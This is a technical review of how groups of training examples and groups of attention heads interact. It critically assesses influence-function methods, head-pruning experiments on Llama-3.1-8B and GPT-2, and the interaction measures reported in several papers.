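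Sums of influences can still rank groups correctly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each dataset, each with 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, to make the test difficult. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were often much too small. They also constructed cases in which the ranking fails, so a correct ranking is not guaranteed even for such simple models.

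### A term for each pair

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the usual estimate of the parameter shift but take into account that the target is curved. A second-order Taylor expansion of f for a shift δ is

change in f ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ,

where H_f is the Hessian of the target. For a group S, let u_S be the sum of its members' u_i. Substituting δ = u_S/N gives

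change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

The first term is the ordinary sum of influences. The second sums κ(i, j) = u_iᵀ H_f u_j over pairs of examples. Each pair of different examples appears twice in the sum, so it contributes κ(i, j)/N². Each example also contributes κ(i, i)/2N², which corrects its separate effect and is not an interaction.

For the two near-duplicates, κ = (−8) × 1 × (−8) = 64, so the pair contributes 0.64. The two corrections to the separate effects add another 0.64 in total, and the prediction rises from 12.8 to 14.08.

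If f is a loss, a positive κ means redundancy and a negative κ means synergy. Heo and colleagues show what determines the sign in logistic regression with two classes:

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) × similarity of a and b,

where y is the label, 0 or 1, and σ is the predicted probability of class 1. Suppose two similar examples both have σ = 0.8. If both labels are 1, the first two factors give (−0.2)(−0.2) = 0.04, and the examples are redundant. If one label is 0, they give (−0.2)(0.8) = −0.16, and the examples are synergistic because together they show the model where the boundary between the classes lies. A similar formula holds for deep classifiers, with the gradients of the logits in place of the inputs.

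### Earlier formulas that track the parameters

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) gives an earlier second-order formula that instead corrects the estimated parameter shift. The correction accounts for the extra weight that the remaining examples gain when a group is removed, and for differences between the group's Hessian and that of the whole training set. The formula still treats the target as linear in the parameters.

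| Method | Change in θ | Change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influences | −1.6 | 12.8 |
| Sum with the pairwise term | −1.6 | 14.08 |
| Second-order parameter shift | −2 | 16 |
| Retraining | −2 | 18 |

The two corrections address different errors. In this example, the interaction is 3.0, and the pairwise term accounts for only 0.64 of it. Adding more zeros to the training data would raise that share to about a third at most, because the rest comes from the parameter shift.

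If the target is a linear function of the parameters, such as the prediction of a linear regression, H_f is zero and so is the pairwise term, but the examples can still interact. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu et al., 2024) proves that removing c identical copies of an example from a linear regression has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value for an example depends on its own label. With h = 0.3, removing two copies has 3.5 times the effect of removing one, whereas a pairwise term of zero implies only twice the effect.

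However, second-order estimates of how parameters shift are unreliable for neural networks. When half the examples were removed from a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues' second-order formula improved the correlation between estimated effects and those measured by retraining by more than 55 per cent. For a small neural network, neither their formula nor the sum of influences correlated significantly with retraining. Heo and colleagues argue that the minimum of a network's loss need not move smoothly as the weights of examples change, whereas the target is a smooth function of the parameters.

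### Approximations and cost

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Heo and colleagues replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to the diagonal to make it invertible. They also ignore curvature between layers and use EK-FAC to build each layer's block from much smaller matrices. For large language models, they compress the gradients to a low dimension d.

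Once u_i and H_f u_i are stored for every example, scoring a pair takes one inner product of two length-d vectors. A pool of 270,000 examples has about 36 billion pairs, so scoring them all is still a large computation. Scoring a group doesn't require going through its pairs, because one can sum the group's u_i and apply the formula to the total.

### Agreement with retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of model and dataset:

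- logistic regression on MNIST
- small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and two numerical datasets, Concrete and Parkinsons
- ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

They built 50 groups for each combination, starting each group from a random training example and adding the 399 examples with the most similar model outputs. For the much smaller Concrete dataset, they used groups of 100. They then retrained from scratch without each group in turn and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in average test loss.

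Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation by up to 0.67 and gave the highest correlation in all six cases. The sum of influences alone ranked groups well on MNIST but had a correlation near zero in the hardest cases. Two other gradient methods, TRAK and TracIn, did about as well as the sum. The formula from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and combining it with the pairwise term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

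The choice of target may partly explain why the pairwise term worked so well. If the trained parameters are close to a minimum of the average test loss, the slope of that loss is small. The sum of influences and the parameter correction both depend on the slope, but the pairwise term does not.

These tests measure how well the formula ranks groups of similar examples, not whether it scores individual pairs correctly. A group of 400 has 79,800 pairs, so errors in individual scores could cancel out. The evidence about pairs comes from averages over classes of images. Average κ was highest between images of the same class and lowest between similar-looking images of different classes, as the formula for logistic regression predicts.

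### Choosing training data without repeats

Influences can also help choose which examples to add to a training set. Taking the examples with the best separate scores tends to select many similar ones. Heo and colleagues instead choose one at a time, and score each candidate i by

−(1/N) ∇f · u_i + (1/N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_i + (1/2N²) u_iᵀ H_f u_i,

where S is the set chosen so far and a lower score is better. The middle term penalises overlap with S. In the example with ten numbers, adding another 10 lowers the test loss by an estimated 6.08, and adding a second lowers it by an estimated 5.44. The actual reductions are 5.55 and 4.22, so the method detects the diminishing return but underestimates it.

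They first selected 500 to 5,000 examples from pools of 5,000 MNIST or FashionMNIST images. Networks trained on these selections had a lower test loss than networks trained on selections made by any other method, at every selection size below the full pool. Selection by separate influence did worse than random selection because its small selections contained only a few classes.

They then selected 13,534 examples, 5 per cent of a pool of instructions and answers, to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. The table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over five seeds. LESS compares the directions of training and task gradients. The similarity column gives the better score from two methods that choose text resembling the task.

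| Task | Random | Separate influence | LESS | Text similarity | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 41.8 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 79.4 |
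| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 79.9 |

Adding the pairwise term to separate influence raised the average from 57.3 to 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection. Half of that gain came from GSM8K, where separate influence did very badly. Both text-similarity methods still did better than the pairwise method on GSM8K, perhaps because its problems all have a similar form. On ECQA, one text-similarity method did slightly better than the pairwise method, and LESS matched it. On ARC-Easy, the pairwise method beat random selection by only 0.4 points.

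The selection took about 31 GPU-hours, compared with 315 for LESS. Almost all of the 31 GPU-hours went to preparing the model and computing gradients. Choosing the examples with the pairwise term took about 50 seconds per task.

Penalising repeats clearly helped, but the language-model comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depends on estimating interactions from gradients, because it includes no method that simply avoids similar text. Also, the formula predicts the effect of adding examples to an existing training set, but the final models were fine-tuned only on the selected examples.

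### Interactions among three or more examples

A formula with only pairwise terms cannot represent an interaction among three examples. Suppose a linear regression has three identical training examples, each with a leverage of 0.3, and removing one has an effect of 1. Removing two has an effect of 3.5, so each pair has an interaction of 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. Adding the exact individual effects and pairwise interactions gives a prediction of 3 + 3 × 1.5 = 7.5 for removing all three, but the actual effect is 21.

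Choosing examples one at a time can also miss such a group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with a line fitted to five points. Removing three of the points together flattens the line, but one of the other two has the largest effect when removed alone. A greedy search removes that point first and never finds the best group of three. For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig found an efficient algorithm that always identifies the most influential group, but it relies on an exact formula that neural networks lack.

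Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, derive a formula for group influence of any order. It assumes that third and higher derivatives of the loss are negligible, and it treats the test loss as linear. With φ(z) = H^(−1/2) ∇ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the loss on example z, the estimate of order k for a test example x is

φ(x) · Σ over i in S of Σ from t = 1 to k of c_t α_t(z_i) φ(z_i),

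where the c_t are constants. The weight α₁ is 1, which gives the sum of influences. The weight α₂(z_i) is the inner product of φ(z_i) with the sum of φ over the group, so it is larger for examples that resemble the rest of the group. Each further weight repeats this calculation using the previous weights.

Their method, AirRep, trains a text encoder instead of computing this formula. The encoder learns from the outcomes of fine-tuning a small language model on 10,000 subsets, and AirRep gives more weight to examples that strongly match the test example. This weighting raised the average rank correlation with retraining from 0.20 to 0.26 on four datasets. The result supports weighting examples unequally, but it doesn't test the higher-order formula.

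Adding more orders may not help much, even when the assumption about derivatives holds exactly, as it does in linear regression. Hu and colleagues show that each order adds one term of an infinite series. For the three copies, the sum of influences gives 10 per cent of the actual effect, a second-order estimate 19 per cent, and a tenth-order estimate 65 per cent.

### Large groups and long training runs

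These formulas all start from the gradients of one trained model, so they become less reliable as the removed group grows. Heo and colleagues removed groups of 400 images from CIFAR-10, less than 1 per cent of the training set. Their results don't show whether the pairwise term would still help if a quarter of the data were removed.

Approximate gradients cause errors even when few examples are removed. *MAGIC* uses exact gradients and achieved a rank correlation of 0.96 when a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 was removed, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It keeps the model's random starting point and the order of the data fixed, which makes the outcome easier to predict. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for such gradients when there are many test examples, but still predicts a group's effect by adding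 up the separate influences of its members.

Long training runs remain difficult for this approach. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), *MAGIC* scores correlated with the effects of retraining at 0.57 to 0.99 over short stretches of training. Over full runs, the gradients grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which multiplies them by at least 10¹⁷ over 10,000 steps. Limiting the gradients' size prevented numerical overflow, but the resulting scores correlated with the effects of retraining at only about 0.2, which was not statistically significant.

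## Attention heads: which ones can be removed together

Switching off an attention head takes one run of the model and no retraining, so researchers can try thousands of combinations even on a model with billions of parameters. The practical reason to do this is pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller and faster. Anyone who prunes a group of heads needs to know the effect of removing them together, which depends on how they interact.

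### Heads that look dispensable one at a time

Suppose heads A and B do the same job, which adds 10 points of accuracy as long as either head works, and head C adds 2 points by itself. Removing only A or only B doesn't change accuracy, while removing only C lowers it by 2 points. Someone who uses these results to choose two heads to remove will pick A and B and lose 10 points, although removing C and either A or B would lose only 2.

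Measuring the losses again after each removal avoids this mistake, because removing B causes a large loss once A is gone. But it doesn't help with heads that are useful only together. If D and E add 3 points only when both work, and F and G add 2 points each, a step-by-step search removes F and G and loses 4 points. Removing D and E would lose only 3.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace research on removing heads back to 2019. That year, Michel and colleagues ablated BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues gave each of 48 heads in a translation model a learnable gate and removed 79 per cent of the heads, losing at most 0.15 points of BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of translation quality. More recently, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found that on average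 more than 12 per cent of heads are inactive. Removing them in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, within 1 per cent of the original.

*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) criticises early pruning methods for evaluating heads in isolation and so missing their overlap. Some current methods still do this, including *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which masks each head on a small set of reasoning problems and uses the resulting damage to decide which weights to remove. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) instead fits gates for all heads at once, which takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Fitting the gates together can account for overlap, but a single number per head doesn't show which heads overlap.

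Selecting heads jointly can also produce a different set on each run. *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained a selector to keep 24 heads of the image model DINOv2. For the version with 144 heads, repeated runs had 20 of the 24 heads in common when the training data had labels, but only 2 when the pruned model learned to imitate the original. This may be because many heads are interchangeable, in which case no single list of important heads exists.

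### Pruning 96 heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate blocks. Each block has 96 heads, and all heads outside the block being studied stay on.

To switch off a head, they set its output to zero before the layer combines its heads. They then multiply the combined output by the number of heads in the layer divided by the number still on. If 8 of 32 heads stay on, for example, they multiply by 4. This keeps the output at roughly its usual size for the next part of the network. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) also found that rescaling clearly improves pruned language models.

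The value function f(S) is the model's accuracy on 120 high-school US history questions from MMLU when only the heads in S are on within the block. The other 111 questions serve as the test set. For each block, Butler and colleagues ran 5,000 random masks at about 1.7 seconds each, which took just under two and a half hours on one H100 GPU. Ablating every pair of the 96 heads once in the intact model would take nearly as many runs, 4,657: one with no heads removed, 96 with one removed and 4,560 with two. With a budget proportional to n·log₂(n), searching all 1,024 heads would take about 81,000 runs, or 38 hours, which would also have been feasible.

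They fitted two surrogates to the 5,000 outputs: ProxySPEX, which derives interactions from boosted trees, and a LASSO with one weight per head. They then used each surrogate to search for the set of heads of a given size with the highest predicted accuracy. A third method, best-of-5,000, uses no surrogate. It draws 5,000 random sets of the required size and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions. Chance partly determines which set is chosen, because an accuracy of 80 per cent on 120 questions has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

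The comparison doesn't include a LASSO with pair terms, and neither do the ProxySPEX tests on input features. Here, that LASSO would have 4,656 unknowns, fewer than the number of runs.

### Test accuracy and its margin of error

Butler and colleagues plot the test accuracies on an axis marked from 0.7 to 0.9, with labels for the lead of ProxySPEX:

| Layers | 50% of heads kept | 66% kept | 83% kept |
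|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11% | +2% | +4% |
| 14–16 | +6% | +1% | +5% |
| 30–32 | +1% | +3% | +3% |

The leads are probably measured against LASSO, as in the paper's other charts, but the caption doesn't identify the baseline or specify whether the labels are percentage points or relative gains. An 11 per cent relative gain on an accuracy of 0.75 is only about 8 percentage points.

With 111 test questions, each question counts for 0.9 points. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

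√(0.8 × 0.2 / 111) = 0.038,

or 3.8 points. If two such models answered separate sets of 111 questions, the difference between them would have a standard error of 5.4 points. A lead would then have to exceed about 10.5 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only the +11% passes this threshold, and only if it is in percentage points.

The pruned models all answered the same questions, so a sharper test can compare two models on the questions that only one of them gets right. If the labels are percentage points, the lead of 11 is about 12 questions. It is significant if the models differ on no more than 30 questions, for example if one alone is right on 21 and the other alone on 9. The lead of 6 is about seven questions, so it is significant only if the models differ on nine or fewer. The lead of 5 could be significant only if it is six questions and the trailing model is never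 right alone. The six smaller leads can't be significant, because even a split of five questions to none happens by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Butler and colleagues don't report how many questions the models differ on.

ProxySPEX leads in all nine comparisons, by an average of 4 per cent, which is some evidence that it chooses better heads. This evidence is weaker than nine separate experiments would give, because all nine comparisons use the same test questions and each row also uses the same 5,000 masks.

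The number of heads kept also matters. A random mask leaves about 48 of the 96 heads on, and only about four masks in 5,000 leave 64 or more. Both surrogates therefore have plenty of data for the 50 per cent column, very little for 66 per cent and practically none for 83 per cent, where about 80 heads stay on. Best-of-5,000 avoids this problem by sampling sets of the right size, but it needs another 5,000 runs for each size.

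Butler and colleagues add in their 2026 summary that pruning guided by ProxySPEX can make a model more accurate than the unpruned version. This is plausible, since *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) also reports that removing certain heads can lead to correct answers on math problems. But an improvement of a few points on 111 questions could be luck.

### Interactions within a layer and between layers

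The Fourier coefficients of the surrogate also show how much of its variance comes from interactions. Butler and colleagues call the squared coefficients spectral energy and divide them into three parts:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The share from interactions within a layer grows almost fivefold from the first block to the last, while the share from interactions across layers hardly changes. Only a third of the possible pairs in a block are within a layer. Interactions within a layer make up 40 per cent of the interaction energy in the first block and 80 per cent in the last.

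Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't respond to each other's output. Any interaction between them must arise later in the network or from using accuracy as the metric. Accuracy scores each answer as either right or wrong, so if two heads each add a little support for the right answer, removing both might make the answer wrong even if removing either one alone would not. Measuring the logit of the right answer instead might eliminate some of these interactions.

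Rescaling also creates interactions within a layer. If a layer has two heads whose outputs, 1 and 3, simply add up, rescaling doubles the output to 2 or 6 when one head is on but leaves it at 4 when both are on. The effect is smaller with more heads. In a layer of 32 heads whose outputs otherwise add up, it would account for about 3 per cent of the variance under random masks, which is not enough to explain the 39 per cent in the last block.

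A larger problem is that the percentages describe the surrogate, and Butler and colleagues report no R² for these experiments. If the trees predict accuracy less well for the late layers, some of the interactions there may be noise. The percentages also don't show the total variance. If removing late heads barely changes accuracy, 39 per cent of the variance there could be a smaller amount than 8 per cent in the early layers.

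When heads are pruned, ProxySPEX has its largest lead over LASSO in layers 1–3, where single heads account for 80 per cent of the energy. In layers 30–32, where interactions account for about half the energy, its leads are only 1 to 3 per cent. This is unexpected, because ProxySPEX should have its largest advantage where interactions matter most. Late heads may matter so little that any reasonable choice of which to prune works, or the leads may be too noisy to compare.

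These results concern one model and one school subject. Kadem and Zheng point out that heads which are essential for one dataset can be redundant for another, so a different exam might give different heads and energies. The experiment never removes heads together from layers more than two apart, so "across layers" refers only to layers within that distance. The pruned models have at most 48 heads off, less than 5 per cent of the total. It is therefore unknown whether the growth of within-layer interactions is a general property of language models, or which heads could be removed from all 32 layers together.

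### Scoring pairs of heads by their attention patterns

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scores combinations of heads without switching any off. Bouchaffra ran three small language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), BERT (110 million) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion), each on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and recorded which token each head attended to most at each position. This sequence of tokens is the head's pattern for that problem.

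The value of a group of heads is the joint entropy H of their patterns, which measures how varied the combined patterns are. For a pair, Bouchaffra calculates the mutual information

I(i; j) = H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j),

which measures how much the pattern of one head reveals about the pattern of the other. For triples, the Möbius formula gives a similar quantity. Bouchaffra calls these values Harsanyi dividends, but they are not interactions in the model's output. Two heads can attend to the same token and pass on different information from it, or attend to different tokens and have the same effect on the answer.

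The paper derives this measure from a theory that treats each head as an agent minimising its "variational free energy", a quantity from statistical physics and neuroscience. According to the theory, removing heads with low scores only slightly disturbs an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing only its own behaviour. After several simplifying assumptions, the free energy of a group reduces to its joint entropy, apart from a constant for each head. The experiments measure only entropies and the effects of pruning, so they can be assessed without the theory. They don't test the theory, because many other scores could also do better than random pruning.

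In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy that 500 problems can give. A head reaches this entropy when its pattern is different for every problem, which is likely for long sequences. When both heads in a pair reach it, their mutual information is also at its maximum, even if the heads are unrelated. Similarly, in a list of 500 people with unique names and phone numbers, each name identifies a phone number, although names and phone numbers are unrelated. Bouchaffra interprets the high values as strong redundancy in the first layer, but unrelated heads would also produce them.

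In GPT-2's first layer, the pair values ranged from 5.4 to 6.2, and heads 0, 1 and 2 had a triple dividend of −5.403. These numbers have the same explanation. Suppose head 1 sometimes repeats a pattern and has an entropy of 5.403, while heads 0 and 2 never do. The joint entropies are then all 6.215, and the Möbius formula gives

6.215 + 5.403 + 6.215 − 3 × 6.215 + 6.215 = 5.403.

This has exactly the reported size but the opposite sign. The pair formula also has the opposite sign from the paper's general formula, which would give −I(i; j). Every triple that Bouchaffra calculated in the three models had a negative value, and the paper presents this as evidence of redundancy among three heads. In GPT-2, at least, the number of problems in the sample is enough to explain the result.

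### Pruning with the triples left out

To choose heads for pruning, Bouchaffra gives each head the score

φ_i = H(i) + ½ Σ over the other heads j of I(i; j)

and removes the lowest-scoring heads in each layer. The sum covers heads in the same layer. The score is meant to approximate the Shapley value while leaving out all groups of three or more.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Pruning GPT-2 by the score increased its perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 30.1 at the 5 per cent level, 31.6 at 10 per cent and 33.4 at 20 per cent. Random pruning at 20 per cent increased it to about 38, but below about 12 per cent, random pruning sometimes did better than pruning by the score.

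Bouchaffra leaves out larger groups, arguing that their interactions are weak or mostly redundant. But the measured triple interaction is about as large as the pair interactions. Each head in GPT-2 belongs to 11 pairs and 55 triples in its layer, and the Shapley value gives pairs a weight of 1/2 and triples a weight of 1/3. If all 55 triples had interactions of size 5.4, they would contribute about 99 to a head's score, three times as much as the pairs. A pruning method also needs to detect redundancy, so redundancy is not a reason to leave larger groups out.

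The effect of leaving them out is easy to calculate if head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 and the other 11 heads in the layer are all at the maximum of 6.215:

| Score | Head 1 | Each other head |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaffra's score | 35.1 | 40.0 |
| Single and pair terms, with the general formula's signs | −24.3 | −27.6 |
| Shapley value, with groups of every size | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The Shapley values add up to 6.2, the joint entropy of the whole layer, whereas Bouchaffra's scores add up to 475. Using the signs of the general formula and stopping at pairs would reverse the ranking, so head 1 would be removed last. Bouchaffra's score ranks the heads in the same order as the full Shapley value in this example, but the pair terms add no useful information. When every pair has the maximum joint entropy, the score equals six times the head's own entropy plus a constant. The method then removes the heads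 with the most repetitive patterns, as a ranking of single heads by entropy would.

The pruning experiment doesn't include such a single-head ranking as a baseline. Pruning by the score beats random pruning at the 20 per cent level, which suggests that the score contains some useful information but doesn't show that pairs contribute to it or that triples are unnecessary. Testing this would require pruning GPT-2 with single-head scores alone, with pairs added and with triples added, and comparing the perplexities.

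## Attention heads: a GPT-2 circuit with every combination tested

Aghilar and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on every combination of ten attention heads, only 1,024 in all. They chose heads whose roles in one task other researchers had already worked out, so we can check whether the measured interactions fit those roles.

### The task and the heads that perform it

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". The right answer is "Anna", because Tom is handing over the keys. The value function f is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the subject's name ("Tom"), averaged over 30 sentences.

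In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a map of the heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. The ten heads in the experiment cover five roles on that map. Heads are numbered by layer and position within the layer, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

- The duplicate-token head (3.0) detects that a name has appeared before.
- The previous-token head (4.11) passes information about each word to the word after it.
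- The induction head (5.5) uses that information to detect the repeated name by another route.
- The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer later heads away from the repeated name. The S stands for subject.
- The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the remaining name to the output.

Aghilar and colleagues expected redundancy between heads with the same role and synergy between heads at different stages of the process.

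### Smallest, standalone and largest gain

Their method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, starts from a component's gain, which is the rise in f when the component is switched on. The gain depends on which other components are already on. The method records the smallest gain in any context, the standalone gain with all the others off, and the largest gain in any context. It then splits the largest gain into three shares:

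- The unique share is the smallest gain.
- The redundant share is the standalone gain minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic share is the largest gain minus the standalone gain.

The AND, OR and adder functions of two components each produce a different kind of share. The last row is the word "never" from the film review.

| Component | Smallest gain | Standalone gain | Largest gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
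|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of an AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input of an OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input of an adder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The method identifies a component's partners using the two pair scores mentioned earlier, since the three shares do not identify them. These scores are the pair's largest synergy and largest redundancy across all states of the other components. With ten heads, the other eight have 256 possible states.

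The method is called stochastic because it samples combinations when there are too many to run. When sampling, it measures a pair with four runs that keep the other components in the same state and use the same replacement values, so most of the noise cancels. For the GPT-2 heads, the variance was several hundred times lower than with four unrelated runs. Leaving aside noise in the outputs, sampling can miss the most extreme contexts, which makes the unique share too high and the synergistic share too low.

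Aghilar and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained on a synthetic function of eight inputs whose roles they knew. Over the 28 pairs of inputs, the synergy scores correlated with the true roles at 0.91, but the redundancy scores correlated at only 0.26. A network may not treat two redundant inputs as substitutes, since it might average them or ignore one. The redundancy scores could therefore be accurate for the network despite the low correlation, but the low correlation is still a reason not to rely much on these scores for GPT-2, where the true interactions are unknown.

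### Heads that look weak alone

Aghilar and colleagues switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over 30 sentences that mention three different names, so the replacement carries no information about which name was repeated. They repeated the experiment with five sets of test sentences. All 5,120 measurements took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

According to the appendix, a combination lists the heads that Aghilar and colleagues kept, not the ones they ablated. The standalone gain is therefore the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. GPT-2's remaining 134 heads must have stayed on throughout, because the standalone gains changed when Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger set of 26 heads. For head 8.6, for example, the gain fell from 0.467 to 0.017. If every head except 8.6 had been off both times, the two values would have been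 about the same.

| Head | Role | Standalone gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 | 1.116 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | 0.441 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 1.508 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 | 0.652 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 | 1.130 |
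| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 1.815 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 | 1.270 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.191 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | 0.783 |

Aghilar and colleagues emphasise heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which do not help when restored alone but have synergistic shares of 1.018, 0.586 and 0.461. They describe these heads as nearly invisible to tests of one head at a time, which is true of 9.9 and 4.11. But restoring 10.0 alone lowers f by 0.235, slightly more than the 0.222 that f gains from restoring the S-inhibition head 7.3.

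The name movers may do harm alone because, with the S-inhibition heads off, they have less information about which name to avoid and may copy the subject's name, which appears twice. With the right heads on, 10.0 and 9.9 raise f by up to 0.783 and 0.534. Both still fall in the bottom half when the ten heads are ranked by largest gain, so neither is especially important even in combination.

The claim also depends on which single-head test is used. As with denoising and noising, restoring one head can miss the inputs of an AND gate that removing one would find. Aghilar and colleagues' complete set of outputs includes the single-head removals, but they do not report those effects separately. Heads that look weak when restored alone might have been easy to find by removing them one at a time.

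### When the redundant share measures opposition

Head 9.6 has the largest redundant share of the ten, 1.368, but most of this comes from contexts in which switching on 9.6 makes the answer worse, not from overlap with other heads. If 9.6 only duplicated other heads, it would add nothing when they were on, so its redundant share would equal its standalone gain, 0.153. Contexts in which 9.6 does harm account for the other 1.214.

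Aghilar and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that head 9.6 is a backup name mover, although their tables list it as an ordinary one. They add that removing it improves f when the main name movers are intact. However, the smallest gain of −1.214 shows only that removing it improves f in at least one of the 512 contexts, and they do not report which heads were on in that context.

Opposition is even clearer among the negative name movers, two heads in the 26-head analysis that write against the name the others copy. Restoring one of them, 10.7, on its own raises f by 1.052, possibly because it suppresses a wrongly copied subject. In its worst context, restoring it lowers f by 2.016. The method gives 10.7 a redundant share of 3.068, but it is not a spare copy of another head, because its effect changes from helpful to harmful.

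### Claims about roles that do not match the numbers

The next table gives the average synergy and redundancy for each combination of roles. The 26-head analysis adds heads to most roles and also includes negative and backup name movers.

| Roles of the two heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
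| Both S-inhibition | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction, S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token, S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Previous-token, S-inhibition | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Name mover, S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Induction, previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Induction, name mover | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
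| Duplicate-token, name mover | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Name mover, previous-token | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Duplicate-token, induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

Some of these results fit the known circuit well. Induction heads supply information that S-inhibition heads use, and the two are strongly synergistic. The duplicate-token and induction heads both detect the repeated name, so either can replace the other. Among the ten heads, this pair is purely redundant.

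In the ten-head results, pairs with the same role have more synergy than redundancy, although Aghilar and colleagues state that such pairs are mainly redundant. Name movers have an average synergy of 0.272 with each other and a redundancy of 0.165, and for S-inhibition heads the synergy is five times the redundancy. Five of the ten combinations of different roles have more redundancy than synergy, although Aghilar and colleagues state that the prediction of synergy between different roles holds. The 26-head results are closer to both predictions. Redundancy is slightly larger than synergy within both roles, and synergy is larger for eight of the ten combinations of different roles.

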